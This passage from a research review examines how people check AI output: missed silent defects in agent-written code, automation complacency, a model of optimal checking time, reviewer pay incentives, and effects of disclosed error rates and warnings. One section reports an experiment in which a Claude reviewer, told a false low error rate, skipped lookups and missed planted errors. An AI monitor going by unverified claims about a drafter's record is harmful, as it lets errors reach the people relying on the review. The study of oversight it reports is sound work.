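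Altogether they fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They did much better in the second round, as a breakdown of their checking shows:

| What participants did about silent defects | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked in some way beyond the automatic checks | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
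| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, but often their checks could not have revealed the defect. People reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. The amount of extra checking hardly changed between rounds, so the gain in the second round came from better checks and better reading of the results.

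Seeing their results probably contributed to participants' improvement. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. But everyone saw their results, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of practice with the tool and the type of problem. Dissanayake and colleagues also do not report how often people suspected the correct functions, which would help show whether participants had become better at finding defects or just more suspicious.

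People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect. For the 43 missed defects with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 cases (79%). Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 between rounds, even though people had seen their failures in between. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. However, they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a defect may make a person feel thorough.

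Tasks in which people fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the remaining defects. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents did not help.

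Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure in the same round, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct function came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more closely, and that a single success may be enough to undo this. They call the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

That caution is warranted because the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the silent defect was always the last task of their round, when they may have been tired or in a hurry. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 9 of 12 defects in the refund function, but only 1 of 12 in a function that merged class times. The difference between 50% and 9.1% remained significant after adjusting for difficulty, but an adjustment based on so few cases is rough.

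The figures for all silent defects were similar before and after a visible failure, at 38.9% and 40%. (The counts for the two orders add up to 13 of 35, which would make the second figure 37%.) This does not rule out an effect of visible failures, because half of the "before" tasks came in the second round, after participants had already seen a visible failure in the first.

The detection rate of 9.1% makes the fading explanation harder to accept. If a failure made people more alert and the alertness then wore off, detection should have fallen only to the usual level of about 39%. The 50% found directly after a failure was only moderately above that level, so most of the contrast comes from the very low score of six people. Perhaps a success straight after a failure is especially reassuring because it looks as if the agent has recovered, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. Even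 in the model that favours recent drafts, one correct draft lowers the expected error rate by only a tenth of its value.

The experiment also provides little evidence about long runs of correct output. Four of the six functions were wrong when the agent delivered them, although a participant who missed the silent defect in the first round would have noticed only one failure before seeing any results. Nothing serious depended on the code either, and one participant found the tasks unimportant and said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. The experiment does show fairly clearly that people can encounter obvious failures, learn that some of the work they approved was wrong, and still feel confident in code whose defects they have missed.

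### Which errors change expectations most

If people learn from the errors they notice, they might learn more from some errors than from others. A lawyer might lower her opinion of an AI system only slightly when it misreads a difficult judgment, but stop trusting it when it gets the client's name wrong. Earlier studies of predictive models found that people thought a model was less accurate when it made errors on easy tasks.

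*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States. Each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then saw a summary of the tool's record and bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. They paid a randomly drawn price if it was no higher than their bid, so it was in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them.

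The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be slightly more than errors on hard ones. One reason the diagrams' difficulty had little effect may be that the tool failed in a pattern people could learn. Anthis and colleagues propose that users may accept a system with odd weaknesses if they can predict where it will fail.

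The bids also suggest that people who had just seen the tool's exact record only partly adjusted their expectations to it. Someone trying to maximize their average winnings would bid 50 cents times the chance of success. On that assumption, the average bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42% after the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, respectively. A fall of 40 percentage points in the observed rate lowered the implied expectation by only 12 points. These estimates are rough, because participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. Some may also have bid low to avoid losing money.

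In three experiments on automatic trains, people reacted more strongly to the kind of error (Müller, 2025, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*). Each experiment had 33 participants, who looked at sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI had highlighted everyone it detected, and participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

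In the first experiment, sequences in which the AI found everyone received an average rating of 95.0. The average fell to 66.2 when the AI overlooked people who were hard to see, such as those who were small or half hidden, and to 53.9 when it overlooked people in plain sight. More obvious errors lowered the rating further, but most of the drop came from overlooking anyone at all.

The position of the overlooked person mattered more. When the AI overlooked someone who was hard to see, the rating fell to 36.3 if that person was on the tracks close to the train, compared with 81.9 if they were far away and off the tracks. Participants gave these ratings even though they had been told in an instruction video that the AI only had to detect people and could not judge danger. The people overlooked in plain sight also tended to be closer to the train, so danger may explain part of the lower ratings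 for obvious errors.

How often the AI failed had a limited effect on ratings. Ratings were higher when it overlooked people in only two of the ten images than when it did so in more, but they were about the same for three failures as for ten. People also rated a whole sequence lower than its individual images. When the AI overlooked people in plain sight, the ten separate image ratings averaged 69.0, against 53.9 for the sequence as a whole. A few bad images seem to have weighed more heavily in the overall rating than the good ones.

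A lawyer who judged AI drafts in this way would react more to one invented case in an important brief than to a dozen wrong dates in routine letters, even if the wrong dates were better evidence of how often the system makes errors. The error rate she expected could then depend largely on which errors happened to be serious. Anthis and colleagues found that participants reacted much less to the kind of error, perhaps because a failed diagram cost them less than 50 cents and endangered nobody.

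Neither Müller nor Anthis and colleagues measured whether people became better at catching errors. Müller's participants saw the original image next to the highlighted one, so they could usually see what the AI had overlooked, and they rated the sequence they had just seen, not the next one. Bids for an AI tool show whether people want to use it, not how closely they would check its work. Someone who no longer trusts a system may stop using it, or may keep using it because her employer requires it and check no more than before.

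## Deciding how much checking an error rate justifies

A reviewer may be right to check less because errors are rare. If an AI system got one draft in 10,000 wrong, a lawyer who opened every citation in every draft would spend thousands of hours for each error she found. The experiments on complacency show that people look less at reliable automation and miss more of its failures, but this doesn't prove that they looked too little.

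### Complacency and the best rate of monitoring

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, raised this objection in 2000. Someone with several tasks cannot watch all of them at once, so even the best schedule leaves gaps in which a failure can pass unnoticed. In the 1993 flight simulator experiment, where malfunctions lasted ten seconds, a person who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would have caught at most half of them. Yet this might have been the right schedule if looking more often would have harmed their work on the other two tasks too much. Moray and Inagaki held that researchers can call someone complacent only after working out how often that person should have looked. They also thought that calling people complacent blames the wrong party. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their remark that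 such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency reflects how people divide their attention. They argued that it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, so even a conscientious person can show it and the term need not imply blame. They also reported that both experts and novices show it, and that simple practice does not remove it. But people who had found a sensible way to divide their attention would also keep to it with practice. The reply addresses blame better than it addresses how much monitoring would have been enough.

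Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to answer the second question for a flight simulation of this kind. They calculated the best way to sample the displays and applied the result to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, so they were not ideal observers. However, they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that complacency caused their poor performance. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. That conclusion can't be general, because a system that never fails needs less checking than one that fails every day.

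Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whom Aerossurance also quotes, suggested in 2012 that investigators drop the word and ask about risk instead. A person who skips a check may have underestimated the risk, or may have judged it correctly and accepted it. Someone reviewing AI output underestimates the risk when they expect too few errors. If they have judged the risk correctly, whether it is reasonable to accept it depends on how much harm an error would do and who would suffer it.

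### The best time to spend on a draft

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a person should check an AI draft. Lijo, an independent researcher, prepared the preprint with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. Its central formula comes from the search theory that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s, so the mathematics is much better established than its application to AI.

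The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | True error rate | 10% |
| V | Minutes spent checking a draft | To be found |
| κ (kappa) | Average minutes of checking needed to find an error that is present | 5 |
| R | Minutes needed to repair an error once found | 10 |
| c | Minutes that an escaped error costs later, whoever bears the cost | 600 |
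| q† | Error rate below which checking does not pay | To be found |

Here c is the cost of an escaped error, not the criterion of signal detection theory.

If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each minute than in the one before.

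The reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves less than a minute of later work. For that minute to help, the draft must contain an error, she must not have found it yet, and she must find it now. The chance of all this is q × e^(−V/κ) / κ per minute. Finding the error saves c − R minutes, because she repairs it instead of leaving it to cause trouble later. She should stop when

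q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile, and V* is zero. In the example, q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. At a true error rate of 10%, the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12.3 minutes. A calibrated reviewer, who expects the true rate, checks for that long and misses 8.5% of the errors, so 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error.

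The same calculation for other error rates gives a surprising result:

| True error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 2.8% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

As long as checking is worthwhile, the share of drafts with an undetected error stays at q†. A better AI system saves the reviewer time, but her clients receive as many errors as before. Lijo notes that quality improves only once the system is so good that the reviewer should stop checking.

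This reviewer makes no mistakes of judgement, even though the third column looks like a severe prevalence effect. Her miss rate is ten times as high at a 1% error rate as at a 10% error rate because the extra errors she would catch would not justify a longer search. (The optimal criterion gave a similar result for a reviewer with a fixed amount of evidence who only has to decide whether to report.) A rising miss rate therefore does not by itself show that reviewers have become careless. A manager would also need to know whether the number of escaped errors per 1,000 drafts had gone up.

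Making drafts easier to check would help more directly. If links from each claim to its source halved κ to 2.5 minutes, q† would fall to 0.42%. At a 10% error rate, the reviewer would then check for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3 and miss half as many errors.

### When the expected rate is wrong

A reviewer decides how long to check based on the error rate she expects, which may differ from the true rate. If the true rate in the example is 10% but she expects 1%, she checks for 0.8 minutes and misses an error in 8.5% of drafts. The table shows the results for this and other expected rates when the true rate is 10%. The last column adds the time that missed errors take up later to her own checking time.

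| Expected error rate | Minutes of checking | Drafts with an escaped error | Reviewer's minutes, including repairs | Total minutes, including later costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 8.5% | 1.0 | 51.8 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 1.7% | 9.7 | 19.9 |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 0.85% | 13.3 | 18.3 |
| 20% | 15.8 | 0.42% | 16.8 | 19.3 |
| 100% | 23.9 | 0.08% | 24.8 | 25.4 |

Expecting an error rate ten times too low adds 33.5 minutes to the total time per draft, including time lost to missed errors, while expecting one ten times too high adds only 7. Both beliefs change the checking time by 11.5 minutes, since the best checking time depends on the logarithm of the expected rate. But an overtrusting reviewer skips the minutes in which she would have found the most errors. She misses 7.6 more errors per 100 drafts, which adds an average of 45 minutes per draft. An undertrusting reviewer spends her extra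 minutes after she has found most of the errors, so she catches only 0.8 more per 100 drafts, which saves about 4.5 minutes per draft.

If the true rate is m times the expected one, the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), provided the reviewer still does some checking. Underestimating the rate loses more time than overestimating it by the same factor, but the difference is large only when the estimate is far off. Expecting half the true rate loses 1.5 minutes, and expecting double loses 1.0. A firm therefore has little reason to worry about whether its reviewers expect 8% or 12%, but good reason to worry if they think errors hardly ever occur.

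The overtrusting reviewer also looks better to anyone who measures only her time, because she appears to save 12 minutes on every draft. Lijo compares this with an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were correct 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were correct 70.6% of the time. A third group, which also received an overview of prompting, took 26.2 minutes and was correct 60.0% of the time. The consultants with AI may have expected too few errors. But they may also have known that a wrong answer in an experiment would matter little to them, in which case even a well-calibrated person would have checked little. An experimenter would have to vary the stakes or tell participants the true error rate to separate these explanations.

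According to Lijo, a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people do weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents another theoretical model, in which workers choose their effort based on a mistaken view of what the AI can do. Their choice again determines whether a more capable system leads to better joint results.

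### Assumptions behind the checking time

The direction of overtrust's effect depends on very few assumptions. No matter how the chance of finding an error grows with time, someone who expects fewer errors will never gain by checking longer, so overtrust can only shorten the check and let more errors through (or leave both unchanged). The exact minutes and the constant escape rate need stronger assumptions: a draft has at most one error that matters, every repair works, and the reviewer raises no false alarms. She also fixes her checking time in advance and wants to minimise the total cost, including costs to other people.

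Lijo tested some of these assumptions by simulation. If a reviewer stops as soon as she finds an error, the escape rate falls from 0.84% at a true error rate of 2% to 0.60% at a true error rate of 30%, instead of staying constant. With two other curves for the chance of finding an error, the logarithmic rule failed, but overtrust still never produced better work.

For legal drafts, the doubtful assumption is the shape of that curve. The formula assumes that a person can search a draft indefinitely and that, if the error is still there, each further minute has the same chance of finding it. Checking citations doesn't work this way. Suppose that the only possible error is one invented case among ten citations, equally likely to be any of them, and that each takes three minutes to open. Every citation is then equally worth opening, so the lawyer should open all ten or none. With the same costs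 as before, she should open them all if the error rate is above 30/590, or about 5%. If the true rate is 10% and she expects 4%, she will check nothing and miss every error, even though her estimate is off by a factor of only 2.5. In the table, small mistakes about the error rate do little harm, but that doesn't hold when the best policy changes this abruptly.

### A small test with AI reviewers

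Lijo also ran an experiment with AI models, rather than people, as reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs that a smaller Claude model had drafted. Each brief gave nine figures from the latest quarterly reports of three companies, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up any of the nine lines in the companies' statements. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes spent and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines would therefore take 27 minutes and save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs (27/600) contained an error.

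When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of a brief's nine lines. It looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews at a 2% error rate, and checked every line in 54% of reviews at 5% and in all reviews at 10% and above. This is close to the abrupt switch that suits the ten citations. Some partial checks would have been slightly better, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

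In the main comparison, the true error rate was 30%. When the instructions gave that rate, the reviewer made at least one lookup in all 40 reviews and missed no wrong figures. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed a wrong figure in 9 of them (22.5%). By the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later.

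Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. It often described the 3% figure as unverified, then checked nothing, and it still missed errors in 17.5% of briefs. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure in the brief, it corrected the figure. It therefore missed errors because it had not opened the lines that would have exposed them, not because it applied a stricter threshold for reporting errors.

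This experiment is weak evidence about people. The reviewer mostly used the costs in its instructions to calculate whether checking was worthwhile, and at a stated error rate of 3% it was not. People rarely know the costs so exactly, and habits, boredom and memories of earlier errors also influence them. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of document. Because nine lookups found every planted error, it could not test the prediction that undetected errors stay constant as error rates change. It does show how a wrong error rate can harm a careful pipeline, because the reviewer correctly handled what it saw but the false rate gave it no reason to check.

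### Paying reviewers to keep checking

The formula for the best checking time includes all the harm from an escaped error, so a reviewer who bears only part of that harm has a different optimum. In the worked case, suppose the firm loses 600 minutes to an escaped error but the reviewer herself loses only 60. Her own q† is then 5/50, or 10%, which equals the true error rate, so she does best to check nothing, even if she knows the rate perfectly. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) also treats overreliance on AI as partly a problem of incentives, since people follow AI advice even when their own judgement would give better results.

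Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that better AI makes this problem harder to solve with pay. Suppose a firm wants the lawyer to check each draft for five minutes and gives her a bonus for every draft that proves correct after her review. With κ at 5, further checking at the five-minute mark has about a 7% chance per minute of finding an error if there is one. If 10% of drafts contain an error, an extra minute raises her chance of a bonus by only about 0.7 percentage points, so the bonus has to be worth about 136 minutes' pay to keep her checking that long. At an error rate of 1%, it has to be worth about 23 hours' pay, and at 0.1%, about 227 hours' pay. The firm would owe this bonus on nearly every draft, because nearly every draft is correct whether she checks it or not.

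Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version, of which they say Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case. To keep effort above any fixed level, expected pay must rise at least in proportion to 1/q as the error rate q falls. This assumes that:

- the firm cannot observe effort and pays only according to whether the work is correct;
- pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct outputs and can never be negative;
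- the reviewer cares only about money and effort, and knows both the AI's error rate and how effort improves her chance of finding an error.

Random spot checks do not change this if the firm pays a fixed amount for each checked draft that proves correct. Nonlinear pay schemes, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy, do not entirely avoid the problem either, but the minimum cost that Yin and colleagues prove for them grows much more slowly as errors become rarer. For a reviewer who values each extra dollar equally, it rises with the logarithm of 1/q, so it triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the minimum for linear pay rises a hundredfold. The actual cost of the best nonlinear scheme may be higher than this minimum.

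The rule that pay can't be negative matters a great deal. At a 1% error rate, fining the lawyer 23 hours' pay for each escaped error would give her the same reason to check for five minutes. The fines would average only about five minutes' pay per draft, because so few errors would escape, but few employees would accept such a contract. The model leaves out professional sanctions, which work somewhat like fines. A lawyer has more reason to check if a court might punish her for an invented citation.

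The steep rise in the bonus also applies to a firm that wants the same amount of checking however good the AI becomes. If the firm wants only the best amount from Lijo's formula, the bonus can stay constant, equal to the harm from an escaped error. In the example, that is ten hours' pay for each correct draft, which is still far too much for a review that takes about 13 minutes. This problem comes more from the difference between the reviewer's interests and the firm's than from the AI's improvement.

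The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work that was written with the help of generative AI, lists three ways a rational firm might respond. It could delay or limit its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary adds that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Bastani and Cachon's model cannot establish that claim about behavior because it assumes people care only about pay and effort.

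A firm can also pay a bonus for catching planted errors, as Yin and colleagues propose. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the firm plants, not on how many the AI makes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, instead model a reward for verification itself. In their calculations, the reward led more workers to verify AI output and narrowed the range of abilities at which using AI lowered work quality, though its effects differed between workers. To give such a reward, the firm must observe checking in some way, for instance by logging the sources a reviewer opens. The lawyer could then earn the reward by opening every citation without reading any of them. Bainbridge saw the same weakness in operators' logs.

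## Telling reviewers how often the AI is wrong

A firm that has measured its AI system's error rate can tell reviewers the figure in one sentence, but reviewers also form expectations from the drafts they check. Experiments comparing the effects of the stated rate and reviewers' own experience give mixed results.

### Told rates against experience

In 2010, Lau and Huang used background colours to tell people how likely a picture was to contain a target. One colour meant a 50% chance and another meant 10%. In some blocks the colours were accurate, while in others the rate was the same whatever the colour. The colours changed how long people searched before answering "absent", but not how many targets they missed, which depended on how common targets really were. Even in later experiments where the colours were always accurate, misses depended on the overall rate of targets, not the chance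 announced for each picture.

In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) describe that work and examine search times more closely. In their first experiment, 15 people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. Nobody told them how common the weapons were, but they learned after each bag whether they had been right.

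| Bags with a weapon | Average estimate afterwards | Misses | Time before answering "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 7% | 15% | 1.2 seconds |
| 50% | 55% | 6% | 1.5 seconds |
| 94% | 92% | 2% | 2.7 seconds |

With feedback, people worked out the rate quite accurately without being told. The number of weapons in the last ten bags had no reliable effect on their search times, so they learned the rate slowly. An earlier study by Wolfe and Van Wert estimated that people judge the rate from about four dozen trials.

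In the second experiment, a cue before each trial gave the true chance of a target. The cue modestly affected how long people searched before answering "absent", but not enough to explain the full effect of prevalence. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that explicit instruction can adjust an expectation built up from experience but can't override it.

Radiologists showed a similar split between time and accuracy. In 2011, Reed and colleagues had them read the same chest X-rays with different expectations of how many were abnormal. They examined the images for longer when they expected more abnormalities, but their accuracy did not measurably change. (Like the 2003 study of radiologists, this one could not have detected a change of criterion.)

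Telling reviewers a higher error rate may still raise their hit rate in document review, even though it did not for the radiologists. A radiologist who spends longer on an X-ray looks at the same image again, but a lawyer who spends longer on a document can open another cited case. The higher rate could therefore help her if it makes her check for longer.

Other experiments also suggest that instructions can affect detection. *Great expectations* (2021) describes two groups who did the same search without feedback. Their instructions differed by one sentence, which implied to one group that a display could hold "0, 1, or 2" targets and to the other that it held one or two. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, instructions that allow for zero targets can shorten searches and lower both hits and false alarms. It also cites letter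 searches in which people told by the experimenters to expect rare targets showed the prevalence effect even after long exposure to the task.

Feedback could explain part of the disagreement. People who learn the right answer after each trial can see when the rate they were told is wrong, while people without feedback have little else to rely on. But the drivers in Kosovicheva and colleagues' experiment were also told the hazard rate, and without feedback it hardly affected their misses. The "0, 1, or 2" wording also does more than change a rate, because people who believe that every display contains a target have no reason to stop before they find one. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) calls the research on explicit prevalence information inconclusive, which seems fair.

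Telling people how reliable a system is can at least have a lasting effect on their beliefs about it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated warehouse task by Barg-Walkow and Rogers. The experimenters told people that an automated system was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, though it was 75% reliable for everyone. The groups told 60% and 75% then underestimated its reliability, even though the 75% figure was accurate, while the group told 90% came closer to the truth.

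However, people with more accurate beliefs about how often a system fails do not necessarily check its output better. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Merritt and others in which people adjusted their view of a system as its reliability changed. The experiment gave no evidence that these adjustments predicted how well people identified the system's failures.

Telling the lawyer the AI's error rate should matter most in her first weeks, before she has much experience with the system. It could also account for the errors she misses, which her own experience leaves out. But at ten drafts a day, she would review more than four dozen in a week. If people learn about drafts as they do about luggage, a rate given once at training may not influence her for long.

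### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

Many organisations don't know their AI system's error rate and can only warn people that it makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain that tested both general warnings and stated error rates.

Participants imagined they were doctors and classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. People can do this almost perfectly on their own. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI suggested an answer. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same 60/40 split between colours. None of its errors came in the first ten samples. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

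The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. While the AI was on, each such mistake was a miss, because the person had accepted a wrong suggestion.

| Group | With the AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
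| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% (no AI) | 6% |

(The figures for Experiment 2 average two equally large subgroups, which saw the AI err in opposite directions.)

The 175 students in the first experiment were told the AI's error rate, its success rate, or neither. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state the error rate than the success rate. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance, and the only clear difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group told nothing, in the second half of the AI phase. In earlier studies, Lacson and colleagues found that the wording made a difference, but Kim and Song found that it did not, and that people accepted less advice after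 either wording than with no information.

The students' own estimates of the error rate are more puzzling. The true rate was 17%. Students given no information estimated 22% on average, closer than those told "20% wrong" (27%) or "80% correct" (35%), yet they accepted the most wrong suggestions. They may have realised how often the AI erred only towards the end, too late to help. Or perhaps being given a figure helped the other groups because it made them think about errors before they saw the first sample, and the exact number mattered little.

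In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read either a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes, or only a sentence about how AI can help. The warning nearly halved the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. It doesn't seem to have made them distrust the AI indiscriminately, because both groups made mistakes 6% of the time on samples where the AI was right, which had the opposite colour split and were about as hard. So people had become better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, which was possible because anyone who looked carefully could see the answer, unlike many errors in a legal brief.

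The third experiment, with 243 people, tested the same warning and found almost no benefit while the AI was on. Warned people accepted 32% of wrong suggestions and unwarned people accepted 35%, a difference that was not significant. People who had never had the AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples, so warned people did far worse with a faulty AI than they would probably have done alone.

Vicente and Matute see a benefit from the warning even after the AI was switched off, but the evidence for it is weak. Unwarned people then made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, and warned people did not, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Pooling the second and third experiments gives a rough estimate that people accepted 24% of wrong suggestions with a warning and 32% without.

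In both AI groups of the third experiment, more than 80% of people said they had noticed errors, and their average estimate of the error rate was about 20%, close to the true rate of one in six. They still accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions. Someone who knows only the error rate doesn't know which suggestions to reject. The overall rate also hid the fact that the AI was wrong on every sample of one kind and on none of the others. A warning that named that kind of sample might have worked better.

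The experiments provide little evidence about how long a warning's effect lasts. In the second experiment, the effect did not detectably fade, but the whole session took about 14 minutes. A reviewer who sees the same notice every morning may soon stop reading it.

Warnings can also do harm when a system is better than they suggest. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with a warning about bias. A reviewer who distrusts a good system could make needless checks or reject correct output.

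### Disclosing an aid's false-alarm rate

The Deusto experiments measured mainly how often people accepted wrong advice. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, separated people's trust in an aid from their accuracy and their readiness to report a target. They had 70 adults search sonar images for mines, which appeared in half of the images. In two of the four blocks, an automated aid drew a box around anything it took for a mine. It was right on 83% of images in both blocks, but it made different kinds of errors:

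| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines it boxed | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Mine-free images it boxed | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Boxes that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Unboxed images with no mine | 80% | 88% |

Before each of these blocks, the experimenters told half of the participants which setting was in use and its false-alarm rate. The other half had only the general warning given to everyone, that the aid was imperfect and its settings could change. The comparison therefore tests what a specific figure adds to that warning. Nobody received feedback during the experimental blocks.

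Informed participants trusted the aid more. Their criterion for reporting a mine also stayed nearly the same in both blocks (1.12 at the low setting and 1.09 at the high one), while uninformed participants were more willing to report a mine when the aid boxed more images (1.12 at the low setting and 1.01 at the high one). Mines were equally common in both blocks, so Knocton and colleagues take the uninformed group's shift as a sign that people were copying the aid. But telling participants how often the aid was wrong did not significantly change their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell images with mines from images without them.

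It is also unclear whether the extra trust was a good thing. Participants were right on 84% of images by their second block without the aid and on 81% or 82% with it, so they had little to gain by relying on it. An organisation that disclosed an error rate and then surveyed its reviewers might mistake greater trust for an improvement, even though its reviewers were catching no more errors.

A false-alarm rate can also mislead people about what an alert means. At the high setting, 79% of boxes were right because half of the images contained a mine. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, the same aid would box about 9 mines and 238 harmless images in every 1,000, so fewer than 4% of its boxes would be right. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future research test the effect of telling people the share of boxes that are right instead of the false-alarm rate.

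Figures for AI drafts have a similar problem. If "95% accurate" refers to statements rather than whole drafts, a draft with 100 statements would contain five errors on average. The lawyer needs to know the share of drafts that contain an error, measured on documents like hers.

### What a label alone conveys

People can form expectations about errors even when nobody mentions a rate. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The mark was always wrong, either too harsh (the fair score was 8) or too lenient (the fair score was 2). Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair score by counting.

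A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points from the fair score. The average gaps that remained after review were:

| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair score 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient (fair score 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences between teachers, the gap for harsh marks was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger under the AI label than under the colleague label. The margin of error on that percentage runs from roughly 8% to 36%, and the unadjusted difference in the table is about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

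The label also mattered less than the presence of a wrong mark. Even when the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, nearly half of the original error remained, although the fair score took only a moment to work out. Teachers did even worse with lenient marks, regardless of who had supposedly given them, perhaps because they disliked lowering a student's grade. No group graded the exercise without first seeing a mark, so the experiment can't show how much the wrong mark itself moved teachers' scores away from the fair one.

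Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. The teachers' ratings don't fit this explanation well. They rated the colleague as more able than the AI whether or not the mark was harsh, though the gap was smaller when it was. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

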